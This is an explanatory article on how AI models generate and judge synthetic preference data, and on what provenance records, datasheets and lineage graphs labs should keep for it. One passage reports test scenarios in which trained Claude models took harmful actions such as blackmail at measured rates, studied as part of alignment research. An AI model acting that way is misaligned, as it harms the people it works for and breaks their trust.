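# Documenting where alignment training data comes from when no human wrote it

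## How models write and judge their own training data

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue a vast body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of post-training uses preference data, which is made up of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better. Training on many thousands of pairs makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that was judged better, so the verdicts convey the values the developer hopes to instil, and sometimes values the developer did not intend.

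At first, people judged which answer in a preference pair was better. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used synthetic preference data, meaning pairs whose answers and verdicts both come from AI models. A generator model writes the answers, and sometimes the prompts, and a judge model, which may be the same model, decides which answer is better. When people give the verdicts, an outsider can at least ask who the annotators were and what guidelines they had. The equivalent information for synthetic pairs is in prompt templates, settings files and model versions, and it is lost unless somebody keeps a generation record, the stored account of how each pair and the whole dataset were produced.

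### One pair, from prompt to training

The easiest way to get prompts is to take them from an existing dataset. The developers of LLM-jp-4, an open family of Japanese and English models, drew most of theirs at random from data they had used in an earlier training step (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Developers can also have a model write the prompts, usually by showing it a few examples and letting it continue the series, which is called few-shot prompting. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and used few-shot prompting to get 140,335 more from a pre-trained model. Models tend to repeat the same few prompts, so developers take steps to vary them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave the generator a different persona for each conversation, drawn at random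 from a public collection.

Next the generator model answers the prompt at least twice. The answers differ because the model does not produce fixed text. At each step it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score $z_i$, and the software draws one token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and makes the two answers diverge. A low one makes them nearly identical, which leaves the judge little to choose between. Bai and colleagues sampled at $T=1$. The LLM-jp-4 developers also used 1.0, but took four answers per prompt and restricted each draw to the likeliest tokens that together held 95 per cent of the probability.

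Bai and colleagues had the judge model choose between two answers in a multiple-choice question. The prompt contained the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and an unfinished line to be completed with a letter. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Rather than use a written choice, the developers took the probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B) and rescaled them to add up to one. Raw probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 would become a label of 0.75 in favour of (A). When the judge reasoned in writing first, the labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues then limited these labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, because models trained on the unrestricted labels gave more extreme answers.

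Many later pipelines have the judge score each answer instead. For LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rated the helpfulness of four answers from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. Judges are also inconsistent, and the order of the answers can sway them. Banerjee and colleagues therefore collected 32 verdicts per pair, with the answers in random order, and used the majority verdict. On average, 91.9 per cent of the votes agreed with the majority on helpfulness prompts and 88.1 per cent on summaries. These figures measure only consistency, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

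The last step is filtering. The LLM-jp-4 developers kept a helpfulness pair only if its better answer scored above 6 and at least two points higher than the other, and they discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller of their two models. These filters clean the data, but they also determine which cases the model learns from, and the two-point minimum excludes close calls.

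There are two ways to train a model on the surviving pairs. In the older one, which Bai and colleagues used, the pairs first train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

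The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pair itself. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training began. Let $g_w$ be the probability that the model now gives the winning answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and let $g_l$ be the same ratio for the losing answer. For a single pair the loss is

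$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\log\frac{g_w}{g_l}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start the two are identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that training makes the winner one and a half times as probable as before and the loser half as probable. Then $g_w/g_l$ is 3, and with $\beta=0.5$, the value used for LLM-jp-4, the loss falls to about 0.46.

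Neither formula includes the principle, the judge's identity, the temperature or the filter. By the time training begins, a pair is a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, with at most a number attached. Nobody can recover the other details from those three texts with certainty, which is the practical reason to record them earlier.

### Three arrangements, 2022 to 2024

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, came first. Its constitution is the set of written principles that a judge model is told to apply. In a preliminary phase, a model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful prompts, and the developers trained it on the revisions. The resulting model then wrote pairs of answers, and a separate pre-trained model usually judged them. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. People still made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness,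 more than two-fifths of the total.

Bai and colleagues argued that tens of thousands of human labels explain little about what a developer is training for, even when the labels are published, because nobody can take in their combined effect. Anyone can read 16 principles. The principles do show what instructions the developer gave, but they are a weaker guide to how the model will behave. In the same experiments, models trained for too long began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most hostile prompts, which a reader of the principles would be unlikely to predict. Crowdworkers still rated models trained with this method as more harmless than those trained on human feedback, and "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", the paper's term for the general technique, became standard in the field.

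The second arrangement used a stronger, outside model as the judge. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale for each score. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 generators, so it sometimes scored its own answers. The judge followed scoring guides, while the generators' prompts included principles from a separate set, added by the developers to vary the answers. Some of these principles were written by hand, but GPT-4 wrote most of them. The dataset was very widely used, though its released scores contained an error.

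In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write and judge its own training data. The model, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them, following instructions to award up to five points for qualities such as relevance and completeness. They averaged three scores for each answer, paired the best with the worst and discarded ties. Training the first model on 3,964 of these pairs with DPO produced a second model, which wrote and judged 6,942 pairs to train a third. The share of wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 per cent to 15.4 and then 20.4. The model's agreement with human rankings also improved, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not. Because the judge was a different model in each round, a record that gives only the model's name would not show which version judged the data.

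This loop still relied on some human data. The first model learned from 3,200 human-written examples and from 1,630 examples of judging, which the developers kept only where the scores agreed with human rankings. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a successor in which the model also judges its own judgments, so that its judging improves along with its answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses another later variant, which has no judging prompt and rewards an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. An auditor of that variant would find no principles governing the rewards.

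### How common it is in 2026

Price explains much of the spread of synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic helpfulness pair at about one cent and a human one at $1.30, estimating the human figure from what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. They trained three open models on each kind of data at equal budgets. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summaries. The model that judged these comparisons agreed with two human readers on 72 and 76 per cent of a small helpfulness sample. The readers agreed with each other about as often, but this is still weak evidence for small differences.

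Synthetic preference data is cheaper than human preference data but has not replaced it. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Lambert judges that synthetic text has "largely won" for example answers that a model learns to imitate. For preference data, synthetic pairs are about as good as human ones in academic studies, yet leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human verdicts are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic verdicts have less noise and more bias. This matters to anyone auditing such data, because a judge model's mistakes tend to point the same way across the whole dataset.

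The other evidence consists of examples and doesn't measure synthetic data's share of training data across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits synthetic data with making post-training less labour-intensive. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and stated that Claude uses it to construct several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens generated from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. So synthetic preference data is routine, but knowing that a developer uses it is little help in estimating its share of the training mixture.

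### What people still decide

People still set the criteria for training data that no human writes. Anthropic's 2024 "character training" is about as close to fully automatic as any published method. Claude wrote the prompts and answers, then ranked the answers by how well they matched a list of character traits. But *Claude's Character* (2024) calls the drafting and adjusting of those traits "a relatively hands-on process", in which researchers closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

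The constitution is the most visible of these decisions, and both its content and its form can change. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles ad hoc, and they reworded some when the model's replies became too accusatory. The 2026 constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons. If the judge read several pages of explanation, a record needs to include more than a principle's number.

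The prompt template surrounds the constitution with fixed wording, into which the software inserts each case. The LLM-jp-4 judge's template included an instruction not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning, a modest value judgment that no constitution contained. Templates also govern any rewriting, where their effect can be large. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and as a final step rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Models trained on the finished data took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in about 1 per cent of test scenarios. The rate was 19 per cent without the final rewriting and 2 per cent without an earlier step that polished the prompts. The models were trained to imitate these replies rather than on preference pairs,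 but the same kinds of template produce both types of data.

Developers also choose the models. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they were trying to remove. *Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline that bars any generator from the same family as the judge, to guard against judges that favour answers from their own family. In that pipeline, the losing answer comes from either the runner-up in the pool or the model in training, so the two answers in a pair can come from different generators. The remaining choices are sampling settings and filters, which look like technicalities and get the least attention. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documents of six model families from five companies and found that they rarely gave details of how developers selected prompts or filtered data.

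### Three questions for a record, and an example

Someone who consults a generation record may want to know what made the data, what instructions were used, or what the data teaches. The names and versions of the models don't identify the instructions, and the same model will give different verdicts under different principles. Even knowing both the models and their instructions doesn't establish what the data teaches.

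Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI system had an opportunity to misbehave but never did. The rate of misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated replies with extra instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing text at the head of a conversation), which led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, and deleted those instructions before training. After training on these replies, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Both sets showed the right conduct, so a reader who checked only for that would have judged them equivalent. A generation record can preserve the deleted instructions, but only testing could show how much they changed the trained model.

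In a hypothetical example, a lab makes 100,000 preference pairs. Its own unreleased model writes 60,000 of the prompts, and the other 40,000 come from a public dataset. The same model writes both answers to every prompt and judges them under a constitution of 12 principles. For each pair, software draws one principle at random, and the model applies it twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order. The lab drops the 18,000 pairs whose verdict changes with the order and trains on the remaining 82,000.

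On the first question, the lab can name one model as both generator and judge, but no outsider can run that model, and the lab may not know the history of the 40,000 public prompts. The lab can answer the second question for each pair only if it stored which principle it drew; the constitution alone narrows the answer to 12 candidates. The third question is harder, and the filter complicates it. Unless the lab counted the dropped pairs by source, the public prompts could account for between 22,000 and 40,000 of the final 82,000 pairs, or 27 to 49 per cent. The filter can also change each principle's share. Each principle governed roughly 8,300 pairs at first, but one that the model applies inconsistently will lose more pairs than one it applies with confidence, so the 12 principles may have very unequal weight in training.

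## What to record about each pair and the whole dataset

The lab in that example could have answered most of the open questions by saving a few more values while its software ran, and it could have started from an existing list of what to record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document, like the datasheet for an electronic component, covering its contents, how it was made and its proper uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to a registry without a datasheet. But the datasheet questions were developed before AI models wrote preference data, and some of them assume that a person produced each item.

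### Which datasheet questions still work

Gebru and colleagues sort their questions into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The motivation questions cover who created the dataset and why, and who funded it. They need no change for model-written data, provided the answer names the team, not the model, as the creator.

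Most composition questions also still apply, and a few suit synthetic data surprisingly well. One is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set. The lab in the example would answer that it kept 82,000 of 100,000 pairs. Another is whether the dataset relies on external resources, and whether anyone guarantees that they will stay constant. The examples given are websites, tweets and other datasets, but the question applies equally to a judge model that another company hosts and can alter or withdraw.

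Gebru and colleagues let dataset creators skip eight questions, on matters such as identifiable individuals, sensitive data, notice and consent, if the dataset does not "relate to people". They count any dataset containing text that people wrote as relating to people, so a fully synthetic dataset would seem to be exempt. The exemption is sensible for consent, since there is nobody to ask, but it is a mistake for identifiable individuals and sensitive data, because a model can repeat names and private details from its own training data. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, also warn that proprietary material one model took in by accident can pass to another model trained on its output. The creators of a synthetic dataset should therefore search the text for such material, then answer the questions on identifiable individuals and sensitive data.

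The questions about collection fit this kind of dataset least well. One is about who took part, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how much they earned. Answering "nobody" would be accurate but useless, so the record should instead give the name, version and settings of each model, with computing costs in place of wages. Gebru and colleagues asked about computing costs and energy use in a January 2020 draft, but not in the final text. The consent question becomes whether the company that provides an outside model allows customers to train other models on its output. The question about ethical review now applies to the constitution. The record should also name the people who write the judge's instructions, because they still shape the dataset even though they don't write the verdicts.

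Two other collection questions apply unchanged. The first is whether the creators observed the data directly, obtained it from subjects or derived it, for instance through "model-based guesses", and how they validated it. A judge model's verdict is a model-based guess about quality, so the lab should report a validation figure, such as the judge's agreement with people on a sample. The second is when the data was collected. The date matters more than it used to because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

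The most valuable datasheet question for AI-judged pairs, found in the preprocessing group, is whether the creators saved the "raw" data. Raw data here means every candidate answer, the judge's complete output and the pairs that filters removed. The last three groups of questions need only small additions, such as a list of the models trained on the data.

Even a fully adapted datasheet describes the dataset as a whole. The January 2020 draft explicitly ruled out using datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. Gebru and colleagues also want people to write datasheets by hand, partly so that creators reflect on what they are doing. That is reasonable for a single document, but nobody could write a record by hand for each of 100,000 pairs. A generation record therefore needs both a row that software writes for each pair as it makes the pair and a dataset-level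 account that a person writes.

### The record for one pair

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the making of alignment data into three stages: producing the answers, judging them and turning the judgments into training data. The record for each pair should cover the prompt and all three stages.

The entry for the prompt's source has to let someone find the prompt again. For a borrowed prompt, that means the dataset, its version and the row. For a prompt written by a model, it means the template and the examples given to the model. The record also needs the exact version of the generator model, either a checkpoint (the saved state of a model at one moment in its training) or, for a hosted model, a dated version name, along with the temperature and the limits on sampling and length. If different models wrote the two answers, each answer needs its own entry. The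 record should include the system prompt even when the lab deletes it before training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the instructions that made their replies much more effective.

For the judge model, the record should include the exact prompt with the template filled in, the principle drawn, and the verdict for each order of the answers. Song describes three biases in judge models, which tend to favour longer answers, answers from their own model family and whichever answer comes first. An auditor can check for the first two from the texts and the model names, but can check for the third only if the record includes the order. The record should identify the winner by answer and not by letter, because "A" refers to a different text after the swap. It should also include any probabilities or vote counts from the judge, because the winner alone doesn't distinguish a vote of 17 to 15 from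 a vote of 32 to 0.

A model can write a plausible rationale that had little to do with its verdict, so the rationale is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still worth keeping, because a mismatch between the rationale and the score can show a fault that would not be visible in either alone.

The record of the final stage should include the outcome of every filter and, if the judge gave several scores, the rule for merging them. For example, a version of UltraFeedback widely used for training reduces the judge's four scores for each answer to a single verdict per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single label has to favour one of them. A lab that stores only the winner makes this choice without keeping the data needed to see it.

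The table below is a complete record for one pair from the running example, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Pair 041377; prompt 038112 |
| Time and software | 14 March 2026, 02:16 UTC; generation run 12; code version 4be1 |
| Prompt source | The lab's model, using prompt template P-3 and example prompts 14, 52 and 90 |
| Prompt | "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuffed paint. Is that legal?" |
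| Generator model | The lab's own model, checkpoint of 9 March 2026, for both answers |
| Generator settings | Temperature 1.0; limit of 600 tokens; random seeds 7701 and 7702 |
| System prompt | S-2, full text on file; absent from the training copy |
| Answer 1 | Full text, 212 tokens: rules vary from place to place; asks where the tenant lives |
| Answer 2 | Full text, 148 tokens: calls the deduction illegal everywhere |
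| Judge model | Same checkpoint as the generator; temperature 0 |
| Judge prompt | Template J-5; full text on file for each order |
| Principle drawn | No. 7, constitution version 1.2: "Prefer the answer that is more candid about what it cannot know" |
| Verdict with answer 1 first | Answer 1, probability 0.99 |
| Verdict with answer 2 first | Answer 1, probability 0.96 |
| Rationales | Two texts on file, each written before the verdict; both object to answer 2's certainty |
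| Filter outcome | Same winner in both orders; kept |
| Training label | Answer 1 preferred; no score attached |

Someone who sees only the prompt, the two answers and the label might guess that the pair teaches caution about legal advice, a preference for longer answers, or the habit of asking a question back. The principle and the rationales make candour the best-supported explanation for the judge's choice, but a model could still learn one of the other lessons.

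### The record for the whole dataset

Some facts apply to the whole dataset. The lab should record who wrote the constitution, along with its version number and full text, because readers can't tell which principle "principle 7" refers to once somebody renumbers the list. It should record the same information for discarded pairs as for the ones it kept, plus the rule that removed each one. It should also keep a change log showing, for every release, whether it added pairs, judged old ones again or altered the constitution.

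The record also needs the name of a person responsible for it, so that an auditor of AI-judged data has someone to ask. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that an organisation building applications on this kind of training must specify the ethics it used and answer questions about whose preferences it included.

| Field | Entry for the running example |
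|---|---|
| Dataset and release | Release 2, 2 April 2026 |
| Purpose | Teach the lab's assistant to follow the 12 principles in everyday advice |
| Person responsible | The head of the data team, by name, with contact details |
| Constitution | Version 1.2, full text; three authors; one outside reviewer |
| Models | One unreleased checkpoint as generator and judge; nobody outside the lab can run it |
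| Prompt origins | 60,000 from the lab's model; 40,000 from a public dataset, with its version and licence |
| Pairs made and kept | 100,000 made; 82,000 kept |
| Discards by origin | 12,600 with model-written prompts; 5,400 with public prompts |
| Discards by direction | The judge chose the first answer shown both times in 13,500 pairs, and the second in 4,500 |
| Effect on principles | No. 7: 8,412 pairs drawn, 7,571 kept. No. 11: 8,290 drawn, 4,974 kept. Ten others on file |
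| Human check | Two employees read 300 kept pairs and agreed with 231 verdicts |
| Personal data | Search of all texts on 28 March 2026; 41 pairs mention a private individual's name |
| Changes since release 1 | The lab reworded principle 11 and judged all pairs again; release 1 remains on file |
| Models trained on it | Two, with the training run for each |

With these counts, the lab can tell that public prompts supply 34,600 of the 82,000 pairs, or 42 per cent. Before, it knew only that the share was between 27 and 49 per cent. Principles 7 and 11 governed almost the same number of pairs at the start, but the model was trained on 50 per cent more pairs under principle 7 than under principle 11.

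The discarded verdicts also show whether the judge favours a position. If it didn't, then in pairs whose verdict changed with the order, it would pick the first answer shown about as often as the second. Here it picks the first three times as often, so it leans towards the answer shown first. An auditor could then check whether this is why principle 11 lost so many pairs. These checks require the 18,000 discarded pairs, which a lab might have deleted as waste.

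### Formats that can hold the record, and the cost

Data cards are the least demanding option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes them as documentation for teams, and the January 2020 draft of the datasheets paper calls the card Google published with its Open Images dataset a lightweight datasheet. A data card is a readable document that can hold everything in the second table, but including 100,000 copies of the first would be impractical. Software also has difficulty checking its prose entries, and a card that describes the judge only as "GPT-4" looks as complete as one that gives the version and the prompt.

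Croissant, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for metadata (structured information about a dataset). MLCommons (2026) presented version 1.1 as adding provenance that programs can act on. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) lets a creator attach provenance to the dataset, a file, a column or an individual value. One of its examples attributes a whole column of labels to a program called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2", which would be enough for a dataset with one judge and one unchanging prompt. The running example draws from 12 principles, so it needs provenance for each value. But the specification's example of provenance for individual values assumes a human annotator, with columns for an identifier, a gender and an age.

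The format allows a lab to adapt that example by putting a software agent in the annotator's place and replacing gender and age with the judge's checkpoint, template and principle. But there are no agreed names for those columns, so two labs could document the same facts in ways that no tool would recognise as equivalent. Croissant also has general fields for describing data collection, but MLCommons defines them as free text, so they have the same weakness as data cards.

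SPDX is an open standard for listing the components of a software product, and version 3.0 added a profile for datasets. Its fields cover the collection process, preprocessing, confidentiality and sensitive personal information. This is useful to a company that already keeps such inventories, because it can list the dataset alongside the software that uses it. But the profile's conformance rules concern licences, so a file can conform without mentioning that an AI model judged the data.

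The fourth option is to save the pipeline files, meaning the code and settings that ran the generation. These come closest to the actual process, but they can still mislead. Distilabel, for example, is a library for building such pipelines, made by the data-annotation company Argilla. Its guide to reproducing UltraFeedback calls for version 1.0.0 or later. The library also contains scoring instructions for a judge model, and it fills in default descriptions of the scores if the user supplies none. If a later release changes that wording, the same pipeline file will send the judge a different prompt. A lab should therefore save the exact version of every library, as well as the filled-in prompts. Pipeline files also contain only the plan for a run, not its results. They won't show which principle the software drew for pair 041377, or that a request failed and the software tried again with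 another model.

No single format is enough. The pair-level fields fit best as extra columns beside the texts, with Croissant describing the columns and a data card or datasheet describing the whole dataset. The pipeline files should go in the same archive. SPDX is worth adding where an organisation already uses it.

Storing these records costs very little. Suppose the prompt and answers of one pair take up 4 kilobytes, the two rationales 3, the two filled-in judge prompts 12 and the settings 1. That makes 20 kilobytes a pair, or 2 gigabytes for all 100,000 pairs. At a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, the lab would pay four cents a month. Making the pairs would cost about $1,000, at the one cent each that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. Copying a 100-kilobyte constitution into every judge prompt would add 20 gigabytes, but the lab can store it once and refer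 to it.

The main burdens of keeping these records are staff time and the risks of disclosure. In the January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues concede that documentation always takes time and can create legal risks or reveal proprietary information. A full record of AI-judged data contains a lab's prompts and templates, which competitors would like to have, and sometimes contains harmful text. These are good reasons to keep the pair-level rows private and publish only the dataset-level account, but they don't justify failing to save the rows.

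### How poor records fail, and how people notice

Outsiders were able to find UltraFeedback's scoring error because the dataset had an unusually rich record. Besides rating each answer on the four qualities, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10. In late 2023, while preparing to train a model called Notus on the data, Argilla's staff sorted the pairs by the winner's score, highest first, read some of them and found that many of the winners were bad answers. They then compared the critiques with the scores and found highly negative critiques beside scores of 10.

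*Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a GitHub issue of 27 November, traced the problem to answers that had received the lowest score but ended up with the highest, a 10. Argilla identified hundreds of cases at first and later about 2,000. Even if each belonged to a different prompt, they would affect only about 3 per cent of the 63,967 prompts. But the error did more harm than the same amount of random noise would have, because Zephyr, a popular open model, had been trained on pairs built from the overall score, and an answer with a false 10 would nearly always become the winner of its pair.

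Without waiting for a fix, Argilla ignored the overall score and chose winners by the average of the four separate ratings, which changed the winner in about half of the pairs. The bug cannot account for that many changes, so the seemingly technical choice to average the ratings instead of using the overall score must have changed far more winners than the bug did.

Benchmarks would have been a poor way to notice either problem, because scores can stay almost the same when half the verdicts in the preference data change. Notus and Zephyr differed only in their preference data. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to general instructions, Notus won 91.42 per cent of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.60 per cent. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34.

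People found the error because Cui and colleagues had published the critiques. If they had released only winners and losers, the 2,000 cases would have looked like odd preferences on the judge's part. The check is also easy to automate, since a program that classifies text as positive or negative could flag hostile critiques that came with high scores. Argilla did not notice at the time that UltraFeedback also contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out, and the scores of both models on that test are therefore probably unreliable. If the dataset records each prompt's source, a developer who thinks to check can remove such prompts with a single filter.

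If a dataset doesn't include rationales or scores, outsiders have to evaluate the answers again. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, examined five open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, and found that detailed annotations for individual pairs were mostly missing. Some datasets recorded which answer won but not by how much. The researchers scored every answer with a separate reward model and found that in four of the datasets, the winner scored higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The fifth dataset had fewer disagreements. It consisted entirely of programming tasks, where faults are easier to see.

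Those disagreements contain some information about quality. Djuhera and colleagues used the scores, along with ratings of the prompts, to select pairs from all five datasets, and the resulting mixture outperformed the best of the five while being 30 per cent smaller. But a disagreement between two models doesn't show which is wrong. It could come from a scoring bug, from two nearly identical answers or from a judge applying a principle that the reward model doesn't account for. A second model's score, obtained years later, can't distinguish these cases, but a record of the principle and the rationale often would.

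Other gaps appear only when someone tries to trace a record back to its origin. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, October 2026) describes one such attempt, an audit of a private collection of synthetic Japanese speech in which care workers hand over to the next shift. People wrote 32 short scenarios. Models turned these into notes, lists of facts and spoken dialogue, and speech software then rendered the dialogue in several voices. The audit covered 113 clips, about an hour and a half of audio.

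Every clip had its transcript, note and list of facts. Two training runs had used the same 182 clips from a fixed list, and each had produced output for exactly the 39 clips held back for testing. An auditor could trace the data from the list to the trained model, but would have trouble tracing a clip back to what produced it. The record identified the generators by floating aliases, which a provider can point at a newer model at any time. Individual clips had no stamp for the speech software or the code that made them. The prompt a model had used to check the texts had no version number, and a later batch lacked the record of one automatic check.

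Chang and Zhu use a thought experiment to show why no later analysis can repair this. In one history, scenario A produced a clip. In the other, scenario B produced an identical clip, and somebody later attached A's label to it. The stored clip, the training list, the training run and the model's eventual behaviour are the same in both histories, so any method that uses only those four things must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Chang and Zhu propose recording the kind of link between two items, so that "generated from" is a different entry from "reviewed as" or "selected into".

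A lab should treat preference data the same way, putting a judge's verdict, a filter's score and a human reader's correction in separate columns and recording who or what produced each. Chang and Zhu also keep all clips from one scenario together in either the training data or the test data, and a lab should do the same with pairs that share a prompt.

Their evidence comes from one company's speech pipeline, so it can't show how common these gaps are. But floating aliases are a risk for anyone who uses a hosted judge model. The lab in the running example controls its own checkpoints, so it can avoid them. A lab that uses a hosted judge should record the dated model version that the provider reports with each response. If the provider offers only an alias, the best remaining evidence is the time of each request, which identifies the model only while the provider keeps a history of what the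 alias pointed to.

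## Tracing the models and datasets behind the data

A dated version name identifies the model that wrote an answer, but not where that model learned to answer that way. Other models probably wrote some of its training data. Training a student model on a teacher model's output is called distillation. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that distillation adds a second layer of uncertainty if the teacher's own sources are unknown.

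*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a programming model built on Qwen3-8B. Its developers trained it on code from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model, with prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. If a lab used X-Coder to write preference pairs and recorded only that name, the record would omit at least four other models. Any of them could have introduced errors, test questions or licence conditions, and a model can pass on traits even through data that seems unrelated to them.

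### Lineage as a graph

Lineage is easiest to record as a directed graph. Each node is one version of a model or dataset, and each link runs from a source to something made from it. The table below lists the links for the running example, again with invented details.

| Source | Made from it | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open base model, version 2.1 | Lab's checkpoint of 9 March 2026 | Starting weights | Training log |
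| 90,000 example answers | Lab's checkpoint of 9 March 2026 | Training data | Training log |
| Hosted commercial model, dated version | 90,000 example answers | Wrote them | Request log |
| Lab's checkpoint of 9 March 2026 | Release 2 | Wrote 60,000 prompts and all answers | Generation record |
| Lab's checkpoint of 9 March 2026 | Release 2 | Judged every pair | Generation record |
| Public prompt dataset, version 1.1 | Release 2 | Supplied 40,000 prompts | Generation record |
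| Posts on an advice forum | Public prompt dataset, version 1.1 | Supplied about half | The dataset's paper |
| Unknown model | Public prompt dataset, version 1.1 | Wrote the rest | Data card: "synthetic" |

The lab can truthfully report that its own model wrote and judged every pair, but that report would leave out the commercial model two steps further back in the graph. Writing and judging have separate links because the data picks up phrasing and mistakes from the model that generates it and preferences from the model that judges it. Each model version has its own node, so every link runs forward in time and self-rewarding training doesn't create a cycle.

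Nobody can follow every branch to its end, since almost any current model leads back to a large part of the web. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) stop tracing at datasets that have no identifiable sources or that came out before 2020, the year of GPT-3. The 2020 cutoff makes sense for datasets, because little model-written text was in circulation before then, but it doesn't help with generator models, nearly all of which are newer.

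A lab could reasonably stop tracing at text with a documented human origin, or at a fixed, published version that has its own record. If a provider discloses nothing about a hosted model, tracing that branch has to stop there too, and the lab should mark the source as unknown instead of leaving the space blank. Leaving out small branches to save work is risky. TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, supplied only about 1.3 per cent of UltraFeedback's prompts, but Li and colleagues found that these included 811 of the test's 817 questions.

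### Reconstructing lineage from documents

Most published datasets have no such graph, so Li and colleagues built a system of AI agents to reconstruct one from papers, web pages and code repositories. It processes each dataset in four steps:

1. It confirms that the dataset exists on the hosting site Hugging Face and sets its release date, using the earlier of the upload date and the date of any paper.
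2. One agent reads the dataset's description and finds links to papers, blogs and repositories. Others fetch those documents and remove irrelevant material.
3. Several agents work in parallel to list the datasets that went into this one, ignoring any that the documents mention only as a benchmark or comparison. For each source they note the type of link, the supporting text and their confidence.
4. Another agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and deletes links whose source is newer than the dataset. It then adds the new sources to the queue, and the process repeats.

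The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 models. Starting from 83 widely used post-training datasets, they produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had an average of 2.92 levels of ancestry, compared with 1.05 for general datasets. The deepest lineage had nine levels.

The graph showed duplication that the datasets' names would not suggest. For instance, open-instruct-v1 included the Self-Instruct dataset both directly and through Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers from Stanford. By exact matching, 46.48 per cent of open-instruct-v1 was redundant, and 17 of the 83 starting datasets were more than 1 per cent redundant.

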